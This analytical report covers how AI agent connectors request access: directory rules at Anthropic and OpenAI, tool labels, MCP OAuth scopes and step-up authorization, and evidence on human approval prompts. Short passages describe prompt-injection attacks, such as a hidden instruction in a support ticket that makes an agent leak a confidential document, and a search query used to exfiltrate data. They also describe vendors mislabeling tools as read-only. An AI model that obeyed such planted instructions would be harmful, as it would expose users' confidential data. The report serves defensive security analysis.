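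V3 clearly changed how extensions work, but it is less clear whether it reduced the access they request. *Manifest V3 Unveiled* also tested 517 malicious extensions and found that V3 removed 87.8% of the browser functions linked to their harmful behavior. Yet 290 of the extensions (56%) could still do harm after the researchers adapted them to V3.

V3 also lets developers request access to every website. *Towards Browser Controls to Protect Cookies from Malicious Extensions* (2024) examined the manifests of 122,951 Chrome extensions in March 2024, when about half had moved to V3. It found that 35.3% requested broad access to websites, almost the same share as for Firefox (35.6%). Some of these extensions need that access, so the figures don't measure over-privilege, but broad requests remained common almost five years after Google announced its narrowest-permission rule.

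*Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) proposes V3 as a template for platforms that host AI agents, because it limits powerful functions and stops extensions from running code they download from elsewhere. The ban on outside code would be hard to apply to most connectors. An extension's code runs in the user's browser, so the store can inspect it before publication. A connector's vendor usually runs the code on its own server and can change it without sending the host a new version. The host can see the tools the connector offers and the calls the model makes, but not what the server does with those calls.

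## Can directory rules make vendors split their tools?

Google reduced phone apps' access most when it set app store rules that developers couldn't ignore. Anthropic and OpenAI control the directories where users find connectors, and both have rules about how vendors divide their tools.

Splitting tools matters because hosts set many of their limits tool by tool. In Claude, for example, an administrator can let a team search Jira, a program for tracking work, while blocking the team from every other Jira tool, according to Anthropic's *Set up role-based permissions on Enterprise plans*. This is possible only because the Jira connector has a separate search tool.

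### What each directory requires

Both companies revise their rules without dating them. The table compares Anthropic's review criteria as of early December 2026 with OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* as of November 7. (OpenAI now calls its connectors plugins, and a plugin can also contain skills.) The last two entries for Anthropic come from its FAQ as of April and its Software Directory Policy as of August.

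| Subject | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and writing in one tool | Rejects it | Rejects it, because every operation needs its own tool |
| Creating, updating and deleting | Prefers separate tools | Requires separate tools |
| Tools that take free-form requests | Allows them if the description names the API | Bars generic executors that reach operations not individually listed for review |
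| Labels | A title, plus a read-only or destructive label | Read-only, destructive and open-world labels, each set to true or false |
| Number of tools | Sets no maximum | Sets no maximum |
| Permissions requested | Sets no limit | Only what the plugin needs to function |

Anthropic defines reading and writing by the type of web request. Programs usually send a GET request to fetch data, a POST request to create something and a DELETE request to remove it. Anthropic rejects any tool that accepts both safe types, such as GET, and types that can change data. Its example is a catch-all tool called `api_request`, which lets the model choose the type. The vendor has to split such a tool into at least two, even if the description explains which requests are safe.

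OpenAI's rule about generic executors covers a less obvious design, in which one tool helps the model find an operation and another runs whatever it found. OpenAI wants to review each operation before a model can use it, and this design would hide most of them. The rule seems recent, since an April 2026 version of OpenAI's guidelines had nothing about executors between the sections on descriptions and labels.

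OpenAI also requires a tool to return only data directly relevant to the user's request. This could limit access in ways that scopes often don't. For example, a tool that finds this week's email shouldn't return last year's, even though Gmail's scopes would permit it.

### Three designs with the same token

Suppose a vendor sells project management software whose API has 40 operations. Twenty read data, and the other 20 create, update or delete it. The vendor requests one token that covers all 40 and could build its connector in three ways.

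| Design | Anthropic's rules | OpenAI's rules | What a host can block separately | What a thief could do with the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One `api_request` tool | Fails | Fails | Nothing | All 40 operations |
| A `search` and `execute` pair | Unclear | Fails | Nothing useful | All 40 operations |
| Forty narrow tools | Passes | Passes, if the tools need the whole token | Each operation | All 40 operations |

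The vendor could fix the first design for Claude by replacing `api_request` with `api_read` and `api_write`. Both could still take free-form requests as long as their descriptions named the API. Customers could then have a read-only agent, which is an improvement, but they couldn't let an agent create tasks without also letting it delete them. Anthropic prefers separate create, update and delete tools, which would solve that problem, but it doesn't require them.

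OpenAI would require separate tools. That requirement probably also rules out combined tools like GitHub's `pull_request_review_write`, which lets a model draft, submit or delete a review. The same tool should pass Anthropic's minimum rule, because all of its operations are writes.

It is unclear whether the search-and-execute pair would pass Anthropic's review. The `execute` tool runs code that can read or write, so it seems to be the kind of mixed tool that the criteria reject. But Anthropic's *Building agents that reach production systems with MCP* (2026) recommends this design for services with hundreds of operations, and calls Cloudflare's two-tool server "the reference example". Anthropic's *MCP Server Dev*, a plugin that helps developers build servers, also offers the design as an option for large APIs. A vendor who follows this advice will build a connector that OpenAI's rules prohibit.

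One compromise would be to split `execute` into two versions and have the server refuse any request from the first version that changes data. The connector would still need only three tools, so it would save almost as much context, and a host could block all writing with one switch. This would clearly satisfy Anthropic's rule, but not OpenAI's.

OpenAI's stricter rule also makes connector drift easier to see, because a vendor has to list each new operation instead of adding it unannounced through a generic executor. It may lead vendors of very large APIs to offer fewer operations, since few would want to write and maintain thousands of tools.

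The design with 40 narrow tools gives customers the most control over the agent, but it doesn't reduce what a thief could do with the token.

OpenAI's limit on permissions helps less than it seems to, because it depends on what the whole plugin needs. If one of the 40 tools deletes projects, the plugin needs permission to delete them, and every user has to grant it. The rule would catch permissions that no tool uses, like the superuser accounts some database servers request. But a vendor can justify a broader request by adding a tool. Chrome's store limits this by holding each extension to a single narrow purpose, while OpenAI asks only that a plugin have "a clear purpose".

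Anthropic leaves the permissions to the vendor and the user. It advises users to review the requested scopes carefully when they sign in, but most people in the Android and Google studies paid little attention to such requests. A vendor also can't make Claude ask for permission one tool at a time, because Anthropic supports OAuth only for a whole server. The server can still apply its own rules to each tool after the user has connected. OpenAI's *Security & Privacy* tells vendors to do this by checking the token's scopes on every call.

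Anthropic also recommends building tools around what users want to accomplish, which can mean combining operations. It says one `create_issue_from_thread` tool is better than four separate tools for reading a conversation, extracting its messages, creating an issue and attaching a link. The combined tool should pass Anthropic's review because the model can't use it for reading alone. It also lets the agent create issues only from conversations. Splitting a tool therefore doesn't always reduce access. It helps when the tool lets the model choose among actions that a customer might want to treat differently.

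### Labels are the vendor's word

Both directories require vendors to label their tools, although the Model Context Protocol makes labels optional. Under the protocol, a host should assume that an unlabeled tool can change or destroy data and reach outside systems. But many servers omit the labels, and hosts vary in how strictly they apply that assumption.

Labels can give a vendor a commercial reason to split its tools. Claude can run a read-only tool without asking the user, while a destructive one may need approval each time. OpenAI requires the destructive label if any of a tool's modes can do something irreversible. If a vendor combines drafting and deleting in one tool, users may therefore have to approve every harmless draft, and splitting the tool can reduce those interruptions.

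The same difference in treatment gives a vendor a reason to label a tool as safer than it is. The label is only the vendor's claim, and the Model Context Protocol warns that a server can label a tool read-only and delete files anyway.

Some wrong labels are probably honest mistakes, because the hosts define the labels differently. Anthropic wants the destructive label on any tool that modifies or deletes data. OpenAI doesn't want it on a tool that only adds something, unless the addition has an irreversible effect. A tool that creates a private calendar event would not be destructive under OpenAI's definition, but one that also emails invitations probably would be. It isn't clear whether Anthropic would want the label on the private version, which adds data without modifying or deleting any.

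An automated check can easily catch an obvious labeling mistake, such as a `delete_event` tool marked read-only, because the name conflicts with the label. As of November 23, OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* lists mismatches between labels and behavior among the common reasons for rejection. The vendor has to correct the label on its server, even if it writes a justification.

A hidden side effect is much harder to catch. Suppose `get_event` returns the details of an invitation but also accepts it on the user's behalf. Its name, description and inputs would all fit a read-only label. The code runs on the vendor's server, so a reviewer couldn't read it and would have to run the tool on a test account and check whether anything had changed.

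A read-only token would be a better safeguard than a more careful review. The calendar service would refuse any change made with that token, so `get_event` couldn't accept the invitation, whatever the tool's label. Model Context Protocol also recommends using the authorization system or the software that runs the tool to enforce any limit that must hold. Neither directory requires vendors to support read-only tokens.

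### What the reviews check

Anthropic scans each submission automatically and, by default, lists it as a Community connector. The submission portal flags tools with missing titles or labels, and the vendor has to confirm that it has run every tool itself. The vendor must also accept seven policy statements on subjects such as financial transactions and prompt injection, but none of them is about limiting permissions.

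Anthropic may then give connectors that seem especially useful a closer review, in which a person tests each tool. Connectors that pass become Verified. Because Anthropic selects connectors for this review by usefulness, a little-used one that can delete a company's database might never receive it. Anthropic may have chosen this approach because a problem in a popular connector would affect more people.

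The Verified label means a connector's tools worked and met the directory's rules when Anthropic reviewed them. It doesn't mean the connector has only the access it needs, and Anthropic tells users that it isn't a security audit. A Community connector's tools can have just as much power, though before users connect one, Claude reminds them that Anthropic hasn't reviewed it in depth.

OpenAI asks for more evidence. As of November 5, OpenAI's *Upload and submit your plugin* required a video, a test account for any service that needs a sign-in, five examples of requests the plugin should handle and three it shouldn't. For example, OpenAI's sample notes plugin should refuse to delete all of a user's notes. These examples test whether the plugin behaves well, but they may cover only a few of its tools. To try all 40 project management tools in five examples, the vendor would need to use an average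 of eight in each.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published figures on how many vendors split their tools because of the rules. The only rejection figure from either company is in Anthropic's FAQ, which in April attributed 30% of rejections to missing labels, the most common reason. This shows that Anthropic enforces the labeling requirement, but not how many submitted labels were false. OpenAI lists four common reasons for rejection: mismatched labels, failed connections, failed test cases and personal data that the privacy policy doesn't mention. Excessive permissions aren't on the list.

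Anthropic could use its own records to look for unneeded tools. According to Anthropic, the dashboard it gives vendors counts calls to only the 15 most-used tools over the past week, so a vendor with 40 tools can't use it to see which of the other 25 nobody uses.

### When an approved connector adds a tool

Vendors can add tools to a connector on Claude without resubmitting it. The July 2026 version of Anthropic's *Manage your listing after publishing* said there was "no scheduled re-review" and that Claude would pick up new tools the next time it connected. By December 1, Anthropic had removed that wording, but vendors could still change tools without resubmitting. The directory policy does mention "ongoing reviews", so Anthropic may check some connectors later.

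OpenAI used to be much stricter about changes to listed tools. In *How to surface mcp server updates for an existing plugin*, jbrodriguez described changing one tool description after approval and finding that ChatGPT still used the old one. A reply explained that any change to a tool required a new version of the plugin and another review. This prevented vendors from adding powers to their listed tools without review, but it also delayed corrections.

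OpenAI now scans published servers daily and reviews each changed tool separately. The table compares the two hosts' current procedures.

| What the vendor changes | Claude | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a tool | No new submission | The tool becomes available after it passes automated checks |
| Rewrites a tool's description or inputs | No new submission | The old definition stays until the new one passes |
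| Changes what a tool does without changing its definition | No new submission | No new submission, and the change takes effect at once |
| Edits the listing's description | A reviewer must approve it | The vendor submits a new version for review |

If a connector grew from eight tools to 24, as Dropbox's did in six weeks, OpenAI would check the 16 extra tools before users got them. Anthropic wouldn't require a check, but a reviewer would have to approve the new tool names before they appeared on Claude's listing, so a customer who relied on the listing could miss tools that were already available.

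OpenAI's checks also have a gap, because OpenAI keeps a copy of each tool's definition but not of the vendor's code. A vendor could make `get_event` accept invitations as well without changing its definition, and the daily comparison would not detect the change.

Neither directory requires new consent from users when a connector gains a tool. A user may see another consent screen if the new tool needs a scope that the token lacks, as happened when OpenAI moved its tools for Google Docs, Sheets and Slides into its Google Drive connector. OpenAI's *Admin controls, security, and compliance for plugins and apps*, as of December 2, says companies might have to authorize new Google scopes before employees could use the tools.

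If the project management vendor later builds a 41st tool that the original token already covers, its users won't see another permission request. Like Chrome's update rule, this encourages vendors to ask for broad access at the start. A connector can then go from reading projects to deleting them without any warning from the host.

ChatGPT lets administrators at some companies choose in advance whether to turn on all new tools, only those that read, or none. The read-only option presumably relies on the tool's label, so a falsely labeled tool could be turned on.

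### The case against stricter rules

Reviews can be slow and confusing, which is hardest on small developers. OpenAI doesn't promise how long they will take. In *App Submission Flow Improvements Roundup*, a developer reports getting the same rejection for failed test cases several times, even though every case worked in the developer's own tests and the server's logs showed no sign that anyone had tried the connector. Alpic, a company that sells a tool for checking connectors before submission, has collected OpenAI's reasons for dozens of rejections. In *Why your ChatGPT App is getting rejected*, it reports that many concerned things like the test credentials rather than the connector itself.

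This is a good argument for simpler reviews but a weaker one against requiring separate tools. Software can generate tools from an API's description, and a vendor can learn from an automated scan within minutes that a tool mixes reading and writing. Checking whether a connector needs all of its permissions takes more judgment, so that check is more likely to delay a small developer.

The directories' rules on ownership may do more to keep narrow connectors out. OpenAI rejects plugins that are mainly unofficial connectors to someone else's service. Anthropic requires vendors to use their own APIs or ones they legitimately pass requests to. These rules help protect users from impostors, but a small company may need the service owner's cooperation to list a read-only alternative to a broad official connector. Users who want to grant less access may then have no other connector.

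Anthropic and OpenAI also offer connectors of their own. Both companies say their rules cover everything in the directory, so in principle these connectors must meet the same requirements as those from outside vendors, but each company judges its own compliance. OpenAI, for example, no longer lists Google Sheets separately from its larger Google Drive connector, so someone who wants help only with spreadsheets has to connect Google Drive. The combined tools are off by default for large organizations but on by default for those with ChatGPT's Business plan. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the change, since one connector is easier to set up than four, but other vendors could say the same about their bundles.

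Finally, a vendor can avoid the directory. Both hosts let customers add a custom connector by entering its web address, and neither reviews these connectors. Anthropic also lets vendors publish a link that fills in the address, so the user only has to check and confirm it. A vendor whose `api_request` tool fails Anthropic's review could send customers such a link the same day.

Custom connectors are also useful because a company may need one for an internal system that it would never list publicly. On Claude, only paying customers can add them, and a vendor that relies on them gives up the directory's free promotion. That is a serious loss for a vendor looking for customers, but a small one for a well-known company whose customers will follow a link from its website.

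## Can the protocol make narrow access the default?

The directories' rules don't cover custom connectors, and Anthropic sets no limit on the permissions that listed connectors request. MCP's own rules for choosing scopes apply to any connector that follows its authorization standard. Under the version released on July 28, 2026, a vendor can start with one narrow scope and ask for others when the agent needs them. But if the vendor doesn't say which scopes to start with, the host requests every available scope.

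### How a vendor's silence produces the broadest request

According to Model Context Protocol, a protected MCP server should name the scopes a host needs when it refuses the host's first request, but a vendor can leave them out. The host then requests every scope in `scopes_supported`, a list that the server's public metadata file can include.

Suppose a file storage connector has four scopes: `files:read`, `files:write`, `files:share` and `files:delete`. A user connects it to find one document, which requires only `files:read`.

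| What the vendor does | What the host requests |
|---|---|
| Names `files:read` in the first refusal | `files:read` |
| Names nothing, but lists only `files:read` in the metadata | `files:read` |
| Names nothing and lists all four scopes | All four |
| Names nothing and lists nothing | No particular scopes, so the authorization server decides |

In the third case, the vendor may have listed all four scopes just to document them. According to the specification, the list is meant to contain only the scopes the connector needs for basic use, but a developer could easily take the name `scopes_supported` to mean every scope the server supports.

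This fallback exists because hosts are general-purpose programs. Claude, for example, can't be expected to know whether a scope a vendor invented is essential or dangerous. Model Context Protocol argues in its security guidance that requesting every scope lets the authorization server and the user decide the permissions on the consent screen, with little friction and in keeping with least privilege.

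That relies heavily on a screen that few people read closely. The same guidance describes an attack that depends on the fallback. The server lists every scope, the host requests them all, and a thief gets the resulting powerful token. Anthropic's *Lazy authentication for MCP servers* confirms that Claude uses the fallback and warns vendors that it "can produce an over-broad consent prompt".

A host could instead request no scopes at first and add them when the server requests them. But that would break any connector whose server can't request a missing scope later, and there may be many such connectors. The current rule keeps them working, but it also lets a vendor who wants broad access from the start get it without doing anything.

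### Asking for one more permission

Now suppose the vendor names only `files:read` in its first refusal. A week later the user asks the agent to delete an old draft, and step-up authorization begins:

1. The host calls the connector's `delete_file` tool and attaches its token.
2. The server finds that the token doesn't cover deletion. It refuses the call with the error `insufficient_scope` and names `files:delete` as the missing scope.
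3. The host adds `files:delete` to the scopes it requested before.
4. The host sends the user to the authorization server, which asks them to approve both scopes.
5. If the user agrees, the host receives a new token and repeats the original call.

When the server refuses an operation, it should list every scope the operation needs, so the user doesn't have to approve one and then immediately another.

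This is less disruptive than Chrome's update rule, which disables the whole extension until the user accepts. A user who refuses to let the agent delete files can still use the connector to read them. A vendor should therefore lose fewer users by asking for access later.

But the security guidance gives vendors some room to request extra scopes. It recommends including related scopes that commonly work together, and permits an "extended approach", which adds any scopes the server expects the host to need soon. This saves the user from repeated requests, but a vendor could also use it to request sharing access the first time a user deletes something.

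### When new permissions replaced old ones

Step-up authorization requires the host and the server to agree on which of them keeps track of earlier permissions. In *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, Soormally describes a test in which they didn't agree. Soormally, who works for WunderGraph, an API management software company, tested the company's MCP server with an example client from the protocol's official TypeScript SDK, a kit of ready-made code for developers.

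The server's tool for reading a list of employees required `employees:read`, and its tool for updating an employee's mood required `employees:write`. The client started with `employees:read` and read the list. When it tried to update a mood, the server required `employees:write`, and the client requested only that scope. The new token could write but no longer read. The next call that needed `employees:read` failed, so the client swapped the scopes back, and the browser opened new authorization pages in an endless loop.

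The protocol's rules at the time had caused some of the confusion. Servers were supposed to repeat the permissions a user had already granted, but in the underlying OAuth standard, a refusal should name the scope that the requested resource needs. WunderGraph's server followed the OAuth standard, and the client didn't keep its own record of the earlier scopes.

A vendor that requested both scopes at the start would never have seen the loop, so the flaw put vendors at a disadvantage for trying to request less access.

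Soormally proposed that the client should request its old scopes together with the new ones. The July 2026 version of the protocol adopted this rule. In *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, Tabata (2026) describes this and several other changes as clarifying established ideas rather than inventing new ones. In June, koic (2026) had already added a matching change to the protocol's Ruby SDK.

### Why few vendors may bother

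Vendors still can't count on hosts to behave alike. Anthropic says Claude doesn't reliably carry forward scopes from an earlier step-up, so it advises vendors to repeat them in each refusal, as the old rules did. For ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Authentication* tells vendors to put the request for more access inside an ordinary tool result. Claude treats such a result as a failed tool call and doesn't ask the user for anything. *Mixed Auth & Scope Escalation Dissonance with MCP Spec*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, points out that OpenAI's instructions conflict with the protocol. A vendor that wants step-up to work in both hosts may have to build it twice.

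The server also has to check scopes before a tool starts running, because after that it may already have begun a successful reply. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Scopes Working Group Meeting* (2026) acknowledged in February that the protocol gave SDK developers no guidance on managing scopes for individual tools, which left the job to each vendor. GitHub had written its own software layer for this, which meant processing each request twice. It still couldn't always tell from a tool's name which scope a call needed, because some tools need different scopes for different inputs.

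In March, SamMorrowDrums (2026), a GitHub developer, proposed building the check into the TypeScript SDK. Vendors would declare the scopes for each tool, and the SDK would send the refusal for them. This would remove much of the work of asking for scopes later, at least for vendors who use that SDK.

Nobody seems to have counted how many connectors use step-up authorization, but there are signs that it was rare in early 2026. In February, gurudatta-stripe (2026) complained in *MCP step‑up consent not exposed for insufficient scope* that users of Cursor, a coding tool, had to log out and start again to grant a missing scope. Someone replied on Cursor's forum that it was hard to find a server to test this with, because all the ones they used "just grant the same permissions as the account". Hosts and server vendors each have little reason to support step-up until the others do.

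Vendors whose connectors use API keys can't use it without changing how customers sign in. Many official connectors in Mastouri and colleagues' study used API keys.

### Access that only grows

The union rule fixed WunderGraph's loop, but it also means that step-up authorization never takes a scope away. If Q is the set of scopes a host has requested so far and R is the set the server now asks for, the next request is:

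Q ∪ R

This set can grow but can't shrink. Suppose a user of the file storage connector always needs `files:read` and has a 10% chance of needing each of the other three scopes in any given month. They need 1.3 scopes in an average month, but if they approve every request, their token will cover an average of about 3.2 after a year.

Step-up still helps this user, because the excess builds up slowly and each unused scope has a 28% chance of never entering the token. It is much more helpful to people who only ever read files. But for a regular user with varied tasks, it mostly delays the broad token.

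Old scopes remain until the user disconnects the connector and starts again, or the authorization server issues a token with fewer scopes than the host requested. MCP has no equivalent of Chrome's `activeTab` permission, which grants access that ends automatically.

A user's refusal may not last either. Under the step-up rules, the host should include the scopes it previously requested, whether or not the user granted them. If a user declines `files:share` when they first connect and later asks the agent to delete a file, the host will request `files:share` again along with permission to delete. A user focused on the deletion could easily approve both.

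### Cloudflare's optional scopes

Users can decline one scope and keep the others only if the authorization server lets them. Cloudflare added this choice in August 2026 for outside applications that connect to its customers' accounts. Vargas, Bouhmad and Rodríguez give MCP servers as a main reason in *From all-or-nothing to task-based OAuth consent*. An MCP server might request many permissions because an agent could in theory use them all, but most users wouldn't want to grant that much.

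A developer can now mark some of an application's scopes as optional. In Cloudflare's example, an application has four:

- `user-details.read`, for reading the user's details
- `workers-scripts.write`, for changing programs that run on Cloudflare's network
- `workers-kv-storage.write`, for changing the data those programs store
- `zone.read`, for viewing the user's websites and their settings

The developer marks the last two as optional. On the consent screen, the user can untick either or both, and the token covers only what remains. If the application later requests just `workers-scripts.write` and `zone.read`, the screen shows only those two.

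The developer decides what the user may refuse. In this example, the user can withhold permission to view their websites but not the seemingly more dangerous permission to change their programs. If a developer marks nothing as optional, users must still accept every permission on Cloudflare's screen or none. Google gives users more control, because they can usually refuse any permission on its consent screen.

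The full set is also selected by default, and most users may leave it that way, as most GitHub users did with its toolsets. Cloudflare says outside developers have created thousands of applications since June, with more than a million authorizations, but those figures predate optional scopes, so they don't show how many developers will offer the choice or how many users will take it.

Optional scopes could even encourage vendors to ask for more at the start. A user who dislikes one permission can untick it instead of abandoning the application, so the vendor loses fewer users by requesting a long list. In the earlier example of asking now or later, at most 30% of users would ever grant write access if the vendor waited until they needed it. An optional write scope that started ticked would match that limit only if at least 70% of users unticked it. Leaving the box unticked at the start would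 probably bring the result much closer to that limit.

### What other designs could do

Several other designs could narrow agents' access. They differ in what they can limit and who has to adopt them, and only some would make it easier for a vendor to request access later rather than up front.

| Design | What it can express | Who has to adopt it | Would it make asking later cheap? |
|---|---|---|---|
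| Scopes shown in the tool list | Which scopes each tool needs | The protocol, vendors and hosts | Partly, because a host could ask once for a whole task |
| Rich Authorization Requests | An action on a particular resource, up to a limit | API owners, vendors and hosts | No, and it could mean more requests |
| Short-lived tokens | How long a token works | Authorization servers | No |
| Task-bound tokens | A part of what the user has already granted | Authorization servers and hosts | It could avoid a second request |
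| Company-managed authorization | Which employees can use which connectors | Companies, hosts and vendors | Yes, for employees |

### Showing scopes in the tool list

A host normally doesn't find out which scope a tool needs until a call fails. A proposal on GitHub, *Can tools/list surface scope requirements to reduce runtime 403s?*, suggests adding each tool's scopes to the tool list the server sends. It argues that a company with more than 100 tools could otherwise run into refusals constantly.

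This could also let one switch narrow both the host's settings and the agent's token. Today, blocking `delete_file` in Claude leaves the token unchanged. If Claude had data showing that only `delete_file` needed `files:delete`, blocking the tool could also remove that scope from Claude's next request.

Vendors would have little reason to understate the scopes, because a tool that declares too little access will fail. They could more easily get away with overstating them. The list also couldn't always determine the exact scope, since that can depend on a tool's inputs. A reply to the proposal suggests treating the list as a guide and making the final decision when the tool is called.

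OpenAI already has its own version, a field called `securitySchemes` in which vendors can state, for example, that a search tool needs `search.read` and a tool for creating documents needs `docs.write`. A developer who tried this reported in *Are ChatGPT docs lying about this MCP tool field existing?* that the field didn't exist in the code library OpenAI's example used. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists no such field among the July version's additions, so other hosts can't rely on it.

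With this information, a host could gather all the permissions for a task before starting it. Peng (2026) drafts a standard way to do this in *OAuth 2.0 Scope Aggregation for Multi-Step AI Agent Workflows*, with a single consent request for the whole workflow. An agent that had to find a contract, edit it and send it to a client would ask once for permission to read, write and share. The vendor would lose fewer users than if the agent interrupted them three times. But an agent often can't predict all its steps, and it might ask for extra scopes in case it needs them.

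### Naming the resource and the action

A scope is only a name, so it can't describe a limit that the API's owner didn't think of. *RFC 9396* (Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, 2023) defines an OAuth extension called Rich Authorization Requests, which adds a field, `authorization_details`, where an application can describe the access it wants in more detail. Moore (2026) gives the example of authorizing a payment of exactly $123.50 to one bank.

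The table shows how this could help with tasks for which existing scopes are too broad.

| Task | Existing scope | What a detailed request could say |
|---|---|---|
| Book meetings but never cancel them | `calendar.events`, which also allows deletion | Create events in the user's main calendar |
| Summarize this week's email | `gmail.readonly`, which covers the whole mailbox | Read messages that arrived this week |
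| Copy a fix from a private repository to a public one | `repo`, which covers every repository the user can reach | Read the first repository and write to the second |

The extension provides the format, but Google would still have to define what "this week" means in a Gmail request, show it clearly to users and enforce it on every call. The extension probably hasn't replaced scopes because API owners would do most of the work, while their users would get most of the benefit. MCP's authorization rules don't build on the extension, so a host can follow those rules without supporting it.

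It could also increase the number of consent requests. A grant for this week's email doesn't cover next week's, so a vendor that fears losing users to repeated requests would prefer `gmail.readonly`. Someone also has to write the requests. If the agent writes them, an attacker who has misled it could make it ask for too much, though the user would at least see a specific request instead of a vague one.

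Another approach leaves the token unchanged and checks each call. In *AuthZen Profile for Model Context Protocol Tool Authorization*, Tulshibagwale and Olivier (2026) draft a standard way for a server, or a gateway in front of it, to check a tool call and its inputs against a written policy. A company could let its agent create calendar events but reject any that invite outside guests. Claude's switches can't do this because they apply to whole tools. Users wouldn't have to approve anything again. But if only the gateway enforces the policy, a thief can bypass it by sending the token straight to the server.

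### Tokens for one task

A short-lived access token doesn't help much on its own if the host holds a refresh token, a longer-lasting credential it can exchange for new access tokens with the same scopes.

The host could instead use that exchange to get less access. OAuth already lets a host request fewer scopes when it renews a token. A user could approve all four file scopes once, and the host could then give the agent a token for `files:read` alone when the task is to find a document. If the user later wanted to delete something, the host could get a token for deletion without another consent screen.

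This design fits vendors' incentives better than most, because the vendor can still request every scope at the start and no one has to approve anything twice. The remaining risk is that an intruder at the host could get the broad credential, which the host would still hold. The host would also need to know which scopes each task required, which is another reason to show scopes in the tool list.

An August roadmap from MCP's maintainers, Model Context Protocol (2026), describes a related problem. Authorization is still "built around a person approving access in a browser", which doesn't suit agents that work while the user is away. The November update, Model Context Protocol (2026), plans work on exchanging tokens and says that an agent's helpers should get narrower authority than the agent itself. The maintainers have moved the next release from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, and describe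 the roadmap as current thinking, not a commitment. The roadmap's list of planned deliverables doesn't include scopes for individual tools or a change to the request-everything fallback.

### Letting the company consent

The last design, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, removes the individual consent screen. It is an optional extension to MCP, now stable, that lets a company's administrator approve a connector once. Employees then get access through the groups and roles they already have in the company's sign-in system. Anthropic was the first to implement it and describes the result as "zero-touch" setup for employees.

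When an employee of such a company first uses a protected tool in Claude, the server refuses the call, which triggers an exchange of tokens in the background. Claude then repeats the call, and the employee sees no prompt. If vendors could use the same process for step-up, they would lose almost no users by asking for more access later.

Asking for broad access would be easy because employees no longer have a chance to object. Whether access stays narrow then depends on the administrator, who may be better able to judge a request than someone in the middle of a task. As with Slack's apps, the vendor also has a reason to ask for less, since one refusal can lose it the whole company as a customer.

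But the administrator has to approve access for many people at once. If one team needs to delete files and another only reads them, the easiest choice is to approve the connector with all four scopes for everyone. Descope, which sells sign-in software, advises vendors to keep the default scopes minimal and to continue checking scopes for each tool even after a company has approved the connector.

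## Can customers narrow access without the vendor's help?

MCP lets vendors request broad access, but customers don't have to let their agents use all of it. They can switch off tools in the host, connect through an account with fewer rights, or put their own filter between the agent and the connector. Switching off tools is easiest, but it takes some effort for each connector and doesn't reduce the token's permissions.

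### What the settings in Claude do

Claude's settings list each connector's tools and let the user choose a permission for each. A permission's effect depends on the mode the user is working in. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork* gives the rules for Cowork, a version of Claude for longer tasks, which Anthropic is merging with ordinary chat.

| Permission | Manual mode | Auto mode | Skip mode |
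|---|---|---|---|
| Always allow | Runs | Runs, but a tool labeled destructive gets a check or a prompt | Runs |
| Needs approval | Claude asks | Runs unless an automated check flags it | Runs |
| Always ask | Claude asks | Claude asks | Claude asks |
| Blocked | Can't run | Can't run | Can't run |

In late October 2026, Anthropic began making Auto the default mode on its Pro, Max and Team plans, while Enterprise plans stayed on Manual. Someone who left `delete_event` on "Needs approval" may therefore no longer get a prompt before a deletion, unless they had chosen Manual themselves.

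"Always ask", which Anthropic is still rolling out, brings the prompt back in every mode. But it covers only one tool, and Anthropic warns that Claude may get the same information through another tool without asking.

Users can also choose which connectors to turn on for each conversation, which helps when two connectors are more dangerous together than apart. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* gives the example of an agent that can read a company's internal documents in Confluence and reply to customers' support tickets in Zendesk. A customer could hide an instruction in a ticket that makes the agent include a confidential document in its reply. An employee who only has a question about the documents can prevent this by leaving Zendesk off.

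### How a company's rules combine

On Enterprise plans, owners can set tool permissions for particular roles as well as for the whole company. If an employee has several roles, the most permissive one counts. Claude then applies the stricter of that result and the company-wide policy, and employees can restrict themselves further, as Anthropic explains. Rank "Blocked" as 0, "Needs approval" as 1 and "Always allow" as 2. If O is the company's policy, R₁ to Rₙ are the employee's roles and M is the employee's own choice, the permission is:

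min(O, max(R₁, …, Rₙ), M)

Suppose a company blocks a deletion tool in its sales role, but its salespeople also have an "all staff" role that always allows every connector. If the company-wide policy also allows the tool, the salespeople can still use it. The administrator has to block it in both roles or for the whole company. Claude warns administrators when roles conflict.

### Is a new tool on or off?

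Vendors can add tools to a connector after a customer has chosen its settings, so a new tool's default permission matters. Anthropic's main guide to connectors doesn't specify this default for the ordinary Claude app. The rules are clearer for some other Anthropic products and for ChatGPT.

| Product | Starting position | When a vendor adds a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, new Enterprise role | Every connector needs approval | Probably needs approval too |
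| Claude for Government | The administrator turns listed tools on or off | The employee decides |
| Anthropic's platform for developers | Every MCP tool needs approval | The new tool needs approval |
| ChatGPT Business | Connectors are on | The administrator can choose a rule in advance |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Connectors are off | The administrator can choose a rule in advance |

On its developer platform, Anthropic chose this default so that newly added tools wouldn't run without approval. When Anthropic introduced connector permissions for Enterprise roles, it set all existing roles to "Always allow" so that nobody would lose access. Those roles therefore had looser starting permissions than new ones.

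In Claude for Government, employees must approve each use of a tool that an administrator has turned on, but they can permanently approve any tool the administrator hasn't listed. A tool that a vendor adds later could therefore have weaker limits than the tools the administrator reviewed.

According to PromptArmor, ChatGPT administrators who make a custom selection of a connector's actions also choose a rule for which new tools are turned on. A rule that turns on only read tools still carries some risk, because a search tool sends the agent's query to an outside service. An attacker who controls that service could trick the agent into putting confidential information in the query.

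### Why approving each action is a weak limit

*Systematization of Knowledge* (Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues, 2025), a survey of MCP security, describes human approval as the main and often the only defense against harmful actions by agents. The most detailed evidence on how well it works comes from Claude Code, which can ask before it runs a command on the user's computer. Users accepted 93% of these prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to its later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

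Most of those commands were probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people weren't reading them. Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who thought they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The automated check used in Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). People caught only six that the check missed, so using both would have blocked 943.

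The testers also refused fewer of the dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

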